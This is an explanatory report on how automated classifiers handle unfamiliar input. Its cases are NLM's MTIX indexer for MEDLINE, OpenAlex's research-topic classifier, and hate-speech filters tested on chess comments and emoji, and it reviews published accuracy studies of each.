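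NLM's *Supplemental Q&A from NLM Office Hours* (2024) describes the three models that MTIX combines. One is a convolutional neural network, which detects short patterns of words. The other two are versions of BiomedBERT, a BERT-type model for biomedical text. The convolutional network takes up to 64 tokens (words or parts of words) from the title and 768 from the abstract. The BiomedBERT models take at most 512 tokens in total, including the journal's name and the names of candidate headings, so the end of a long abstract sometimes does not fit.

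MTIX averages the three models' scores for each heading, and a heading whose average is above a decision threshold becomes a major topic of the paper. For example, if the models score Hip Fractures 0.95, 0.85 and 0.60, its average is 0.80, and it becomes a major topic if the threshold is 0.75. Some headings can never be major topics, including the check tags, such as Humans, Animals and Female, which describe whom or what the researchers studied.

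Averaging helps when one model makes a mistake that the others don't. It helps much less with a new heading, because all three models lack examples of it.

### How well MTIX handles the headings it knows

The National Library of Medicine (NLM) compared MTIX with manual indexing on a test set of about 32,000 papers. Human indexers had also chosen 76% of the headings that MTIX assigned (its precision), and MTIX assigned 72% of the headings that they had chosen (its recall). MTIA's precision was 74%, but its recall was only 49%. NLM had tuned MTIA to assign fewer headings with higher confidence. It often suggested seven or eight per paper, while human indexers used to choose 10 to 15. MTIX averages about 13.

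These figures measure agreement with the human indexer's choices, but two indexers often choose different headings for the same paper. NLM therefore asked indexers to review 185 papers. Where MTIX and the original indexer disagreed on a heading, the reviewers consulted the full text and judged which was right.

They rated almost two-thirds of MTIX's extra headings as equivalent to the original indexing or better, another quarter as partly right, and only 12% as wrong. They judged almost two-thirds of the missing headings to be real omissions. Counting the equivalent and better headings as correct raised precision on these papers from 72% to 88%, but recall only from 67% to 69%. The National Library of Medicine applied these results to MTIX as a whole and estimated its precision at about 90% and its recall at about 77%.

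The check probably shows that most of MTIX's apparent false headings are acceptable. But the indexers rated only the disagreements, so they would not have caught a wrong heading that both MTIX and the original indexer assigned, or a concept that both left out.

The scores in the NLM Technical Bulletin are also based on a sample of papers from 2017 to 2022, which falls within the period of the training data. Even if NLM kept those papers out of training, the scores measure how well MTIX handles the subjects and headings of those years. In February 2024, someone asked NLM whether it would take corrective action if performance fell below some level. NLM had set no such level because it did not expect performance to decline, although it planned to keep evaluating the system. That expectation is reasonable for stable subjects such as anatomy, but harder to defend for a field whose vocabulary changes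 every year.

MTIX also has weaknesses unrelated to novelty. It does better on organisms, chemicals, diseases and anatomy than on psychology, sociology, policy and methods. The National Library of Medicine explains that human indexers were less consistent in the weaker areas because the concepts are more abstract and overlap. MTIX learned from their inconsistent indexing. In these areas, it is more likely to omit a heading than to add a wrong one.

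### Why new headings are difficult

MTIA could use a new heading as soon as NLM added the heading and its synonyms to the dictionary. Existing rules about proteins also applied automatically to a new protein. MTIX needs many examples of papers with and without a heading to learn when to assign it.

Human indexers used to produce such examples. They would have applied a heading introduced in 2015 to suitable papers, and a few years of MEDLINE would have made a good training set. Automation ended most manual indexing, and in 2024 the National Library of Medicine acknowledged that, as a result, it could no longer supply training data for new headings.

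Training MTIX on its own output wouldn't solve the problem. If it never assigns a new heading, its output contains no examples of that heading. It could also learn to repeat its earlier mistakes. Amar-Zifkin and colleagues describe how MTIA gave the heading Infant, Newborn to a study of undernutrition among older adults in Ethiopia. This probably happened because MEDLINE had 275 records on undernutrition in Ethiopia about infants and only 26 about older adults. The researchers warn that such errors will become more frequent if automatically indexed records serve as the basis for later indexing.

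In 2024, NLM temporarily indexed new headings with technology similar to MTIA, which used word matching and handwritten rules, while the neural network assigned established headings. According to NLM, the change from MTIA to MTIX made little difference for new headings. The precision of 76% and recall of 72% are a poor guide to indexing accuracy for them, because MTIX's advantage comes entirely from training on examples.

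For the 2025 heading Generative Adversarial Networks, word matching would easily find a paper whose abstract contains that phrase. It would miss one that describes "two networks trained to outwit each other" unless someone had added those words to the list. Adding the abbreviation "GAN" would match more papers but could also match the wrong ones, because the same letters can stand for something else. This example is hypothetical, but MTIA did make such mistakes. It gave the heading Copper to a paper on chronic urticaria, a skin condition, probably because the abstract shortened the name to CU, and Cu is the chemical symbol for copper.

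A neural network can't apply a new heading well without examples, but some errors under a new heading may have other causes. This distinction matters for **Overdiagnosis**, which means diagnosing someone with a disease that would never have harmed them. NLM introduced the heading on 7 September 2021, according to *Trends in use of the new MeSH term "Overdiagnosis"*. NLM fully automated indexing seven months later, so indexers had little time to produce examples by hand.

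The project set out to check whether papers with the heading were about overdiagnosis rather than related concepts such as misdiagnosis or false positives. *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025* (Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues, 2026), a review of 64 publications, mentions that the heading was "misapplied at times". It gives no error rate and doesn't identify which papers MTIX had indexed. Since 2021, human indexers, MTIA and MTIX could all have assigned the heading. People also index abstract, overlapping concepts like this one inconsistently. So the review doesn't show that the errors came from a lack of examples, though they might have.

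New headings also divide the literature by date. The *Overdiagnosis* entry in a Czech edition of MeSH directs readers to Medical Overuse for 2016 to 2021, so someone who searches only for Overdiagnosis may miss papers from those years even if MTIX makes no mistakes.

### What has changed since 2024

In early 2024, NLM planned to spend much of the year experimenting with ways to generate training data for new headings, possibly with help from other AI systems. By 2026 it was retraining MTIX on the new vocabulary. The annual update ran late, and in December 2025 NLM announced in the NLM Technical Bulletin's *MeSH and PubMed Baseline Release Scheduled for January 2026* that existing records would not get the 2026 headings until early 2026.

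NLM completed that update by 30 January 2026, according to the NLM Technical Bulletin's *PubMed 2026 Baseline Released* (2026), but the retraining was still under way. MTIX was expected to keep assigning some 2025 headings for two to three months, a period that should have ended by late April 2026. NLM does not appear to have announced whether MTIX has stopped assigning them.

Updating records is simple when NLM has only renamed a label. In 2026, NLM renamed the publication type Congress to Conference Proceedings, so a program can replace one with the other. Evidence Synthesis, however, was a new publication type. The records of suitable papers may have no single old label for a program to convert, so a person or an algorithm has to look at the papers again. NLM did not explain how it would handle such cases.

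The announcement also did not explain where the examples for retraining came from, or whether word matching still covered new headings in the meantime. NLM may have found a good source of examples, but showing that MTIX has learned the new headings would require testing it on papers that belong under them and measuring precision and recall for those headings alone. The averages over all of MeSH could stay at 76% and 72% even if MTIX missed every paper on a new subject, because each new heading makes up a tiny share of the total.

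### Apple trees, copper and missing concepts

Wilson tested how automated indexing handles a familiar word with several meanings. *Malus* is the scientific name for apple trees and the MeSH heading for the trees and their fruit. Wilson searched PubMed for all records that an algorithm had given this heading without human review, and found 1,705. Wilson read the titles and abstracts, then checked the full text where the heading looked wrong or uncertain.

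The heading was wrong on 135 records, or 7.9%, and Wilson could not obtain the full text needed to judge another eight. Most of the errors (80) came from figurative language, such as "bad apples" or "comparing apples to apples". Another 50 came from names or technical terms, including 23 references to Apple, the technology company, and eight to a method of filming eye surgery called the Miyake-Apple technique. Four came from acronyms and one from a mention of Isaac Newton.

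The errors mainly concern MTIA and earlier versions of the software. MTIX indexed only 82 of the records, all correctly. Giustini and colleagues nevertheless attribute the 135 errors to MTIX in their review, which makes the current system look less accurate than it was in the study.

MTIX made no errors in 82 records, but that sample is too small to show that it never makes this mistake. Its true error rate could be as high as about 3.6% at the 95% confidence level. The result is still encouraging, because about 5% of records of papers from 2023 and 2024 had the wrong heading. If MTIX made errors at that rate, the chance of seeing none in 82 records would be only about 1.5%. Wilson did not look for papers about real apples that lacked the heading, so the study measures precision but not recall.

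Amar-Zifkin and colleagues, four librarians who examined MTIA's work from February and March 2023, found that missing headings were the main problem. They drew a random sample of 998 records that no person had reviewed and excluded 287 that contained too little information or fell outside clinical health, the field they knew best. Two librarians independently listed the main concepts of each of the remaining 711 papers before seeing MTIA's headings. Two members of the team settled disagreements about whether the headings were adequate.

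They judged the headings inadequate for 334 records, or 47%. For 307 records, the headings left out an important concept. For 68, MTIA had used a broad heading when a more precise one was available, and for 17 it had attached a subheading to the wrong heading. Some records had more than one problem. One study of flu vaccination after heart attacks and similar events had headings for influenza and vaccination, but none for cardiovascular disease. MTIA had also added Seasons, presumably because the title mentioned seasonal flu.

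The 47% doesn't measure how often headings were false. A paper on monitoring brain activity in epilepsy was given the major topic Systemic Lupus Erythematosus, an immune disease, and one librarian still rated the record as adequate because all the expected concepts were there. The team came across other strange headings but didn't record them systematically. MTIA assigned Brassica, the cabbage family, to a paper about cauliflower-shaped warts, and Neoplasms, the heading for cancer, became a major topic of a study of patients without cancer.

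The librarians were not trained indexers, and they had to agree only on whether a paper's headings were adequate, not on its main concepts. They had no manually indexed comparison group, so the study can't show how much worse MTIA was than a human indexer. The result is consistent with the 49% recall NLM measured for MTIA. MTIX raised recall to 72%, so its share of inadequate records is probably lower, but the recall figure alone isn't enough to calculate it. In *Assessing the performance of the National Library of Medicine's Medical Text Indexer*, Amar-Zifkin and Landry (2026) described plans to repeat the study on MTIX, this time with agreement on the concepts first, but they had no results to present in June 2026.

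Most of these errors involve familiar words in a new setting, one of the three kinds of unfamiliar input. MTIA matched words to a dictionary, and its rules did not cover every meaning. It was not a neural classifier that had learned the wrong meaning of "apple" and given it a confidence score of 93%. The errors therefore show how important context is for choosing the right heading, but not how confident a neural network would be in the same situation. MTIX seems to have handled the context well on apples.

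### Two searches for one editorial

In January 2022, the journal *Nature Cancer* published an editorial about the spread of cancer, "Tackling Metastasis". In May 2025, the editorial's MEDLINE record still had the headings Football and Athletic Performance, and none related to cancer. Wilson cites the record as an example of an automated indexing error. The word "tackling" probably caused the error, and the algorithm was probably MTIA, since NLM introduced MTIX two years after the editorial was published.

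A sports doctor looking for research on football injuries might begin with this search:

Football[mesh]

The results would include the cancer editorial. The doctor could dismiss it after reading the title, losing only a few seconds. A systematic reviewer who has to screen thousands of records would lose more time if many of them had wrong headings.

A cancer researcher might search for:

Neoplasms[mesh]

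PubMed automatically includes narrower cancer headings in this search, but the editorial has none of them either, so it won't appear in the results. The researcher has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Adding more cancer headings would not help, but searching titles for the word "metastasis" would find the editorial, along with papers that mention metastasis only in passing.

A wrong heading does less damage when the paper also has the right ones. In an example Wilson describes, a paper about the risk of falling after a fracture had the heading Seasons, presumably because "fall" is the American word for autumn. It also had the headings Aged and Fractures, Bone, so a broad search about falls in older people could still find it.

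Missing an editorial rarely changes medical advice, but missing a clinical trial might. Askin, Ostapyk and Epp (2025), in *Filtering failure*, studied a common search filter that can hide trials because of a single missing heading. Systematic reviewers often use it to remove animal studies:

exp animals/ not humans.sh

This expression selects records that have an animal heading but not the Humans heading, and the reviewer then removes them from the results. The filter keeps papers about both people and animals as long as they have both headings. If an algorithm gives a human trial of a milk-based diet an animal heading and omits Humans, the filter removes the trial.

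Askin and colleagues used a standard search to find randomized trials among papers from 2021 and 2022. They then looked for human studies among the records that the search's filter had removed. They also separated the records by indexing method. In the "curated" group, a person had reviewed the algorithm's headings.

| Indexing method | Records removed by the filter | Human studies among them | Human clinical randomized trials among them |
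|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | 4,865 | 205 (4.2%) | 67 (1.38%) |
| Curated | 3,062 | 69 (2.3%) | 7 (0.23%) |
| Manual | 2,517 | 56 (2.2%) | 5 (0.20%) |

About one in 73 of the automatically indexed records that the filter removed was a human clinical trial, nearly seven times the rate for manually indexed records. Askin and colleagues suggest that the filter could remove one human study per 100 automatically indexed search results, but their percentages are based only on the records it removed, so the share of all results would be lower.

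The comparison doesn't prove that the algorithm caused the entire difference. NLM introduced automation journal by journal and chose which records to curate, so the three groups may contain different kinds of papers. But the likely reasons for the errors suggest that the algorithm contributed. Of the 205 human studies, 32 mentioned earlier work on animals and 39 involved an animal product, such as meat or milk. A few used animal words in another sense, as in "click a mouse". Of the 56 manually indexed human studies, none mentioned earlier work on animals and only two involved an animal product.

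The same team repeated the search for MTIX in *Still a filtering failure?*, using 2,285 records from May to December 2024 that the filter had removed. MTIX was significantly more accurate than MTIA at telling human from animal studies, according to Giustini and colleagues. This result agrees with NLM's own tests, in which MTIX did especially well on check tags. But older human trials that MTIA labelled as animal studies will stay hidden from searches that use the filter unless someone corrects the labels.

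### Which records people check

Human curators still review about a third of automatically indexed papers, generally within two weeks. According to the NLM Technical Bulletin, they focus on areas with the greatest impact on users. They check publication types such as clinical trials and systematic reviews, and papers that involve genes or proteins, which are among the most common search topics. For MTIA, NLM also kept a list of headings that the algorithm might assign because of metaphors, and curators reviewed every paper assigned one of them.

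NLM's published criteria for reviewing MTIX's indexing concern a paper's subject and importance. They do not list low confidence as a reason for review, although NLM may use MTIX's scores internally. MTIX already computes scores that could help to choose papers by uncertainty, an approach that a later section examines.

Choosing by importance makes sense, because a mislabelled clinical trial can do more harm than a mislabelled editorial. But "Tackling Metastasis" was an editorial, not a trial or systematic review, so it probably contained little about any particular gene. A person who read the title would have noticed the football headings at once, yet they were still there more than three years after publication. A paper on a new subject could have the same problem if it fell outside the priority areas.

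When curators check automated headings, they usually change nothing. In *Characterizing curation*, Garlock and Amar-Zifkin (2026) downloaded all 25,439 records that PubMed added over five days, then re-downloaded them regularly to track changes. During that time, 1,084 records went from automated to curated, and 23% of these had headings added or removed. Another 110 went from automated to fully human indexing, and all of them had changes. Together, the two groups make up far less than a third of the sample, but PubMed also contains many records that NLM does not index, and curators may have reviewed others before the first download.

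NLM selects about a third of records for review, and in Garlock and Amar-Zifkin's sample, about three-quarters of the newly curated records kept the same headings. Giustini and colleagues therefore overstate what the figure means when they describe curation as "necessary" for about a third of records to correct errors and missed concepts. The error rate could be higher or lower among unreviewed records than among reviewed ones, because the curators don't choose papers at random.

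Users can also report errors, and NLM reads and answers every report. After librarians complained, NLM stopped the phrase "red flags" from triggering the heading Emblems and Insignia, and "sex assigned at birth" from triggering Infant. Reporting works well for absurd headings that a searcher happens to see. Users are much less likely to report a missing heading, because the paper never appears in their search.

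Searchers can at least find out which records no person has checked. PubMed has a public marker for them, which they can add to any search. Wilson collected the apple records this way:

Malus[mesh] AND indexingmethod_automated

Records that curators reviewed have a different marker, and manually indexed ones have none. The automated marker doesn't distinguish MTIA from MTIX, so Wilson separated them by date of indexing, with 23 April 2024 as the first day of MTIX. A systematic reviewer could also use the automated marker to lose fewer human studies to the animal filter, by removing only those apparent animal studies that a person had indexed or reviewed. The reviewer would then have to screen the automatically indexed ones by hand. In the search by Askin and colleagues, that would have meant reading 4,865 more records to recover 67 human clinical trials.

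## OpenAlex: a fixed list of topics for all research

NLM revises MeSH every year, so a new medical subject eventually gets a heading. OpenAlex, launched by the organisation OurResearch in 2022, is a free database of about 322 million papers, books, datasets and other works. It covers all research with a fixed list of 4,516 topics, which comes from works published up to 2023. Universities and governments use OpenAlex to count an institution's publications and citations on a subject, so a wrong topic can affect these statistics even if nobody looks at the paper.

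### A list built from citations

OpenAlex's list of topics started with *An open approach for classifying research publications* (2024), by van Eck and Waltman of Leiden University. They took 71 million articles, conference papers, preprints and book chapters from 2000 to 2023, along with the 1,715 million citation links between them. An algorithm grouped works with relatively strong citation links, on the assumption that such works share a subject. This produced 4,521 groups, with each work in exactly one group.

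The groups had no names, so van Eck and Waltman gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, the titles of each group's 250 most cited works and asked for a name, keywords and a short summary. Naming all the groups cost just under $50. OpenAlex turned the named groups into its 4,516 topics and placed each in one of 252 subfields, which belong to 26 fields and four domains.

This method reflects how researchers cite one another, but a field needs a citation record before it can form a group. The data came from a copy of OpenAlex dated 21 November 2023, so a field that emerged in 2025 has no group of its own and its papers have to go under older topics. Works from before 2000 didn't shape the list either. *bitnet classifier explorer* replaced OpenAlex's field labels on 14.6 million papers because its developers found that the labels were less reliable for papers from 1900 to 2000.

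Unlike MeSH, OpenAlex's list of topics has no regular revision, and OpenAlex's guide, *Topics*, gives no schedule for adding new ones. When OpenAlex replaced its classifier in October 2026, it kept every topic's name, description and place in the hierarchy. *Topic classification of synchrotron experiment proposals using the OpenAlex model* (Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the OpenAlex team intends to improve the list, but that the topics were expected to stay the same in the near term. A stable list makes it easier to compare one year with another, but it also hides new fields.

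### Two classifiers and their scores

Until October 2026, OpenAlex used a classifier that estimated which citation group a work would belong to from its title, abstract, journal name and references. Each topic had between 10 and 75 "gold" works, which were highly cited and belonged to that topic alone. The classifier checked whether a new paper cited a gold work, or cited another work that did. A neural network combined this evidence and gave each topic its own probability. OpenAlex kept the three topics with the highest probabilities, and a filter could then remove any with low scores.

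The new classifier is a version of Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. OpenAlex trained it on 2 million works that a larger model, Claude Opus 5.5, had labeled with topics. The classifier uses a work's title, abstract and source, but not its references. A topic's score is the estimated probability that it is the work's main topic. OpenAlex reports that topics with a score of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. The main topic has a score of at least 0.9 for about 64% of works, and it is right for 94.5% of those.

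Second and third topics can appear in the record even when their scores are close to zero, so anyone who counts all three equally will include some topics that the classifier rated very unlikely.

The classifier can also mark a work as "not classifiable", and about 10% of works have no topic. This label resembles "none of these" in the three-label example, but OpenAlex uses it mostly for records with too little text, such as data files and specimen records. A paper from a new field usually has an abstract with enough text, so it would probably still get a topic. That topic might get a low score, but the calibration figures don't show whether it would, because they are averages over all works.

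On random works, the new classifier's main topic matched the choice of two AI judges 81.7% of the time, compared with 24.8% for the old one. OpenAlex acknowledges that this test favours the new classifier, because the judges used only titles and abstracts. The improvement was smaller on arXiv papers, where the new classifier's broad field matched the category the authors had chosen 83% of the time, compared with 75% for the old one.

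### Experiment proposals at a synchrotron

Tan and colleagues tried the old classifier on the proposals scientists must submit to use a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. The classifier was not built for this kind of document. The European Synchrotron Radiation Facility in Grenoble sorts its proposals into only 12 disciplines, so it was considering OpenAlex's topics as a more detailed alternative.

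The researchers ran the classifier on 5,384 proposals. The proposals are not public, so the researchers used the reports that scientists write after their experiments, which very often have the same titles and abstracts. A proposal has no journal name, so they entered its discipline instead.

Experts then evaluated the only 209 proposals that had a title, an abstract, a discipline and at least one reference the researchers could identify. The proposals' mix of disciplines was similar to that of the full collection, but Tan and colleagues accept that the selection could have introduced a bias. Proposals without usable references would plausibly have done worse, since the old classifier relied on references.

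Three experts from a panel of 18, all co-authors of the paper, judged each proposal. They marked each of the classifier's topics as relevant (1), unclear (0.5) or not relevant (0). A topic counted as correct if its average score was at least two-thirds, for example if two of the three experts found it relevant.

| Topics on a proposal | Correct on average | Relevant according to all three experts |
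|---|---|---|
| At least one | 92% | 74% |
| At least two | 60% | 31% |
| Three | 16% | 2% |

On average, 56.0% of a proposal's topics were correct. Some of the other 44% were borderline, because the experts often disagreed with one another (their agreement was 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The classifier tended to get the details wrong rather than the general area. In 73 of the 627 individual reviews, the expert found no relevant topic, but in 55 of those the expert found at least one relevant subfield, and in another eight at least one relevant field.

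The classifier's scores didn't match the experts' judgement well. The typical gap between a topic's score and the experts' average rating, measured as a root mean square error, was 0.565. If the classifier gives a topic 0.95 and only one of three experts finds it relevant, the gap is 0.62. Giving every topic a score of 0.5 would have been more accurate, with an error of at most 0.5. Tan and colleagues attribute the classifier's error to top topics that often scored above 0.9, although the experts approved topics unanimously much less often. The scores could still have ranked good topics above bad ones, but the paper doesn't examine this.

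The filter for low scores removed only one of 627 topics (three for each of 209 proposals). The proposal that lost a topic kept its other two, and all three experts rejected both.

One mistake clearly came from a familiar word in a new setting. The classifier assigned a topic about diamond materials to a proposal that mentioned a "diamond anvil cell", a device that squeezes samples between diamonds. Other errors involved very unusual experiments, proposals that covered many subjects, and references that the software had extracted incorrectly. The experts did not judge topics on ordinary journal articles, so the study can't show how many of the errors occurred because the documents were proposals. The old classifier's 24.8% on random works, though measured differently, suggests that it made many mistakes on ordinary works too.

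Science blogs were another unfamiliar kind of document. Front Matter's *Rogue Scholar is improving subject classification (Version 3)* (2026) describes how a blog archive used the part of the old model that works on titles and abstracts. After a few hundred posts, the archive chose a minimum score of 0.25, and more than half of the posts fell below it. Many of these covered webinars or general tools, so the low scores were often appropriate. But the model labelled a post about a declaration on open research information "Optics and Image Analysis" with a score of 0.40. Raising the cutoff to 0.40 would not have removed that label and would have rejected too many correct topics.

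Tan and colleagues recommend showing the suggested topics to scientists as they submit a proposal, so that they can delete any wrong ones immediately. They advise against labelling old proposals automatically, because no author would check the labels. Their results apply only to the old classifier, and the new one may do better on proposals, especially those without references.

### Abstracts that are not abstracts

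Database errors can also give a classifier unfamiliar text. In *One in Eight OpenAlex Abstracts Has Integrity Issues*, Kim, Holst and Ginis (2026) randomly sampled 10,000 English-language journal articles that had at least one citation and supposedly had an abstract. They found problems with 1,205 of the abstracts.

| Problem | Abstracts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too little content | 353 | Only the conclusion, with no mention of the disease studied |
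| Bibliographic or repository data | 185 | A citation, or a log entry with a file name and size |
| Wrong section of the paper | 167 | The opening of the introduction |
| Web page text | 150 | A cookie banner or navigation menu |
| Cut off | 139 | Text that stops mid-sentence |
| Placeholder | 109 | "Abstract not available" |
| Text from another kind of document | 102 | A correction notice |

Two people and two AI systems first rated 1,000 of the abstracts, and the two people settled the disagreements. Claude Opus 4.6 then classified all 10,000. On the first 1,000, it agreed with the human decisions 96% of the time, but it rejected 30 abstracts that the people had accepted and accepted 10 that they had rejected. If its error rates were the same across all 10,000, the people would have rejected about 1,060, or roughly 11%. The problem was more common in older papers, affecting about 20% of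 those from before 2000 and 6.5% of those from 2020 to 2025. Kim and colleagues left out papers that are uncited or not in English, and they expect higher rates among them.

The study did not cover the topics these records receive, so it doesn't show how many of those topics are wrong. The abstract does affect the classifier's output. When Tan and colleagues removed it, the old classifier's output changed for 88% of the 209 proposals, compared with 58% when they removed the title. But a changed output isn't necessarily worse, and a record with a bad abstract usually still has a correct title and journal name.

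The effect of a faulty abstract probably depends on what is wrong with it. An abstract that stops halfway is still about the right subject, and so is an introduction used in place of an abstract. A cookie banner contains no information about the subject, and may contain words that point to a different one. Thousands of records share the same description of ChemInform, a service that summarises chemistry papers, which could push them all towards the same few topics. The "not classifiable" option may not help, because the abstract field does contain text. Comparing each record's topics with and without the faulty abstract would show how serious the problem is. OpenAlex already reruns its topic model when abstracts improve, and did so for 1.27 million works that gained an abstract, according to its *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026).

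### Wrong topics in research statistics

OpenAlex uses a work's main topic to choose which works to compare it with. Its field-weighted citation impact, described in OpenAlex's *Citations*, divides a work's citations by the average for works of the same type, year and subfield. It counts citations from the year of publication and the next three years.

Suppose a paper has 12 citations and the average in its subfield is 6. Its impact is 2.0, or twice the average. If the classifier gives it a topic in a subfield where the average is 16, its impact falls to 0.75, and the paper appears to be below average. A wrong topic within the right subfield would leave the figure unchanged.

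When OpenAlex switched classifiers in October 2026, citation impact and citation percentiles changed for most works at once because it had assigned them to different topics. OpenAlex published before-and-after profiles for countries and for 109 institutions that support it.

Errors don't necessarily cancel out when OpenAlex adds up topics into profiles of authors and institutions, and the same error rate can distort a small subject's total much more than a large one's. Suppose a university has published 1,000 papers on machine learning and 200 on robotics, and the classifier puts 10% of each group under the other topic. Robotics loses 20 papers and gains 100, so its total is 280, or 40% too high. Machine learning falls to 920, only 8% too low. A field with no topic always has a total of zero, and its growth looks like growth in older fields nearby.

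The effect can be easy to see on one person's profile. In *Unpacking OpenAlex topics classification*, Pasin (2024) found two unexpected research areas on Pasin's own author page, and a publication on medieval Scotland under a topic about Wales. Pasin was spot-checking the old classifier and knew the papers. An administrator comparing thousands of researchers would be much less likely to notice such oddities.

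A defensible topic can also distort subfield totals, because each work counts towards only one subfield. *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the database, describes an article on regulating animal cruelty in China that had no topic related to law. If this happens often, a law school's profile will understate its legal research, even though each topic fits the activity the paper studies.

Until October 2026, wrong topics could also lead to wrong keywords, because OpenAlex derived a work's keywords from its topics. For example, the paper that announced the first detection of gravitational waves had the keyword "Black hole (networking)" (Jason, 2026, *OpenAlex keywords are finally good*). A new system that works directly from titles and abstracts raised the keywords' accuracy from 44% to 91%.

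The Financial Times uses OpenAlex's citation impact in its Research Insights ranking, according to Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University. However, judging research quality may not require very precise topics. Thelwall (2025), in *Is OpenAlex suitable for research quality evaluation*, found that OpenAlex's broadest classification produced the best citation indicators, and that plain citation counts did at least as well as nearly all the indicators that adjusted for field. Ranking institutions by broad field would avoid many errors from confusing neighbouring topics, but it wouldn't show which institutions work on a new subject.

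Another option is to add up probabilities instead of labels. *bitnet classifier explorer* does this for authors' profiles, using each paper's three most likely fields. A paper that is 60% likely to be physics and 40% likely to be chemistry adds 0.6 to the author's physics total and 0.4 to the chemistry total. This preserves the classifier's uncertainty, but a paper with a confident wrong label still adds almost its full weight to the wrong field.

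### Works with no topic

In early 2026, OpenAlex users had the opposite problem. Augustyn (2026), in *Topics missing from many works in latest snapshot*, reported that about 27% of documents had no topic, including more than 32 million articles. Another user, Christos Petrou, replied that the gap began in October 2025 and ended by January, with a peak in November, when probably more than 80% of papers had no topic. On 3 March, OpenAlex's chief technology officer, Casey Meyer, announced that the team had added topics to 35 million works that day. Meyer did not give a cause, so there is no reason to think the classifier rejected these works as unfamiliar.

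OpenAlex later cleared another backlog of 17.9 million works. According to the August 2026 version of OpenAlex's *Topics*, 39.6 million works, or 12% of the total, lacked a topic because they had too little information to classify.

Missing topics can also distort statistics. These were concentrated in a few months, so the number of papers in almost any subject would have seemed to fall sharply in late 2025. Petrou complained that the gap made it hard to analyse that year. If the missing topics had been spread evenly, every subject would have lost the same share of its papers, leaving their relative sizes unchanged.

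Users could at least see the gap and measure it. This filter finds every work without a main topic:

primary_topic.id:null

No filter finds the works with a wrong topic. Low scores can suggest where to look, but checking only low-scoring works misses errors made with high confidence. Running the classifier on works it had skipped filled in their topics, but rerunning the same classifier on a mislabelled paper would normally produce the same wrong topic.

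## Hate-speech filters that met chess talk and new slang

Unfamiliar inputs can cause a hate-speech filter to flag a harmless post, which can silence its author, or to pass a hateful one, which leaves its target unprotected. These errors affect people more directly than a wrong paper topic in OpenAlex, which changes a statistic.

### Chess comments that looked like hate speech

On 28 June 2020, YouTube blocked the channel of Antonio Radić, a Croatian chess player with more than a million subscribers, according to The Independent. YouTube cited "harmful and dangerous" content, gave no further reason and restored the channel within 24 hours. Radić suspected that the phrase "black against white" had caused the block. YouTube does not appear to have confirmed this or said whether a program or a person made the decision.

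The incident prompted Rupak Sarkar and Ashiqur KhudaBukhsh to check whether hate-speech classifiers mislabel chess talk as racist. For *Are Chess Discussions Racist?* (2020), they ran two classifiers on 681,995 comments they had collected from 8,818 videos on five popular chess channels. One classifier was trained on about 25,000 tweets that people had labelled as hateful, offensive or neither. The other was a version of BERT trained on the labelled forum posts in *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* (2018).

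The Twitter classifier flagged 1.25% of the comments, or about 8,500, and the forum classifier flagged 0.43%, or about 2,900. People read 1,000 flagged comments and found that 82.4% were harmless. If that share holds for everything the Twitter classifier flagged, it wrongly flagged roughly 7,000 comments, or 1% of the total. The OECD's *YouTube AI Wrongly Flags Chess Content as Hate Speech, Blocks Popular Channel* (2021), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, wrongly gives over 80% as the share of all chess comments that a filter could misclassify. It also presents Radić's guess about the cause as fact.

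Hate is probably rare on chess channels, and where hate is rare, most flags are wrong even if the filter is good. The 82.4% therefore doesn't by itself prove that chess vocabulary confuses classifiers. Suppose 200 of 100,000 comments are hateful, and a filter catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 180 hateful comments and 998 harmless ones, so 85% of its flags are false alarms.

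Better evidence comes from the words in the flagged comments. On a poster about the study, Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh (2021) report that "black", "white", "attack" and "threat" triggered the classifiers. A simple filter shows how this can happen. Suppose it starts every comment at −3.0 and adds 0.9 for "white", 1.1 for "black", 1.3 for "attack" and 1.2 for "threat", because these words were more common in hateful training posts than in harmless ones. It then turns the total into a probability:

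p(hateful) = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

A comment that contains only "attack" has a total of −1.7 and a probability of 15%. "White has a strong attack, but black has a threat too" has a total of 1.5 and a probability of 82%. A person would recognize the subject as chess if the comment also included "bishop" or "checkmate", but the filter gives those words a weight near zero if its training posts never mentioned the game.

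The classifier trained on the white supremacist forum made fewer mistakes, possibly because even the harmless posts there often mentioned black and white people, so those words alone were a weaker sign of hate.

### Hateful posts that pass as harmless

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) designed *HateCheck* to test for both kinds of error. They interviewed 21 people from 16 organisations that deal with online hate and reviewed earlier research, then wrote 29 small tests with 3,728 sentences in total. Eighteen of the tests contain hateful sentences, and the other 11 contain harmless ones with similar wording, such as "I love immigrants" as a counterpart to "I hate immigrants". At least four of five annotators agreed on the label of every sentence.

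Perspective API, a commercial filter, correctly labelled 90% of the hateful sentences but only 48% of the harmless ones. It got 98% of the harmless swearing right, but only 28% of the harmless uses of slurs by the groups they usually target. It also flagged more than 80% of the sentences that quoted or mentioned hate to condemn it. SiftNinja, another commercial filter, correctly labelled 87% of the harmless sentences but caught only 9% of the hateful ones.

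Röttger and colleagues caution that such tests give only indirect clues about the cause. Their two BERT classifiers offer a good clue, because they shared a design but were trained on different collections of tweets. One correctly labelled 17 of 19 harmless uses of one slur, but none of 15 harmless uses of another. The other classifier got none of the first slur's 19 uses right, but 11 of the second's 15. The difference probably comes from which harmless uses appeared in each collection.

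HateCheck contains no emoji, so *Hatemoji* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) introduced HatemojiCheck, a set of 3,930 short statements. In some, an emoji replaces a threat, an insult or the name of a group. Others are close variants with a different target, the opposite sentiment or no emoji.

Perspective detected 98% of hateful statements that named a group in words, but only 14% when an emoji stood for the group. It detected none of the 288 statements in which emoji replaced both the group and the threat or insult. The emoji changed the form of the statements but not their meaning, so the errors were clearly caused by unfamiliar inputs.

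The same weakness also produced false alarms. When Kirk and colleagues replaced a violent emoji with a friendly one and left the group's name in words, Perspective still labelled 80% of the statements hateful. Its labels seem to have depended on the group's name and very little on the emoji.

### New slang, dialects and scripts

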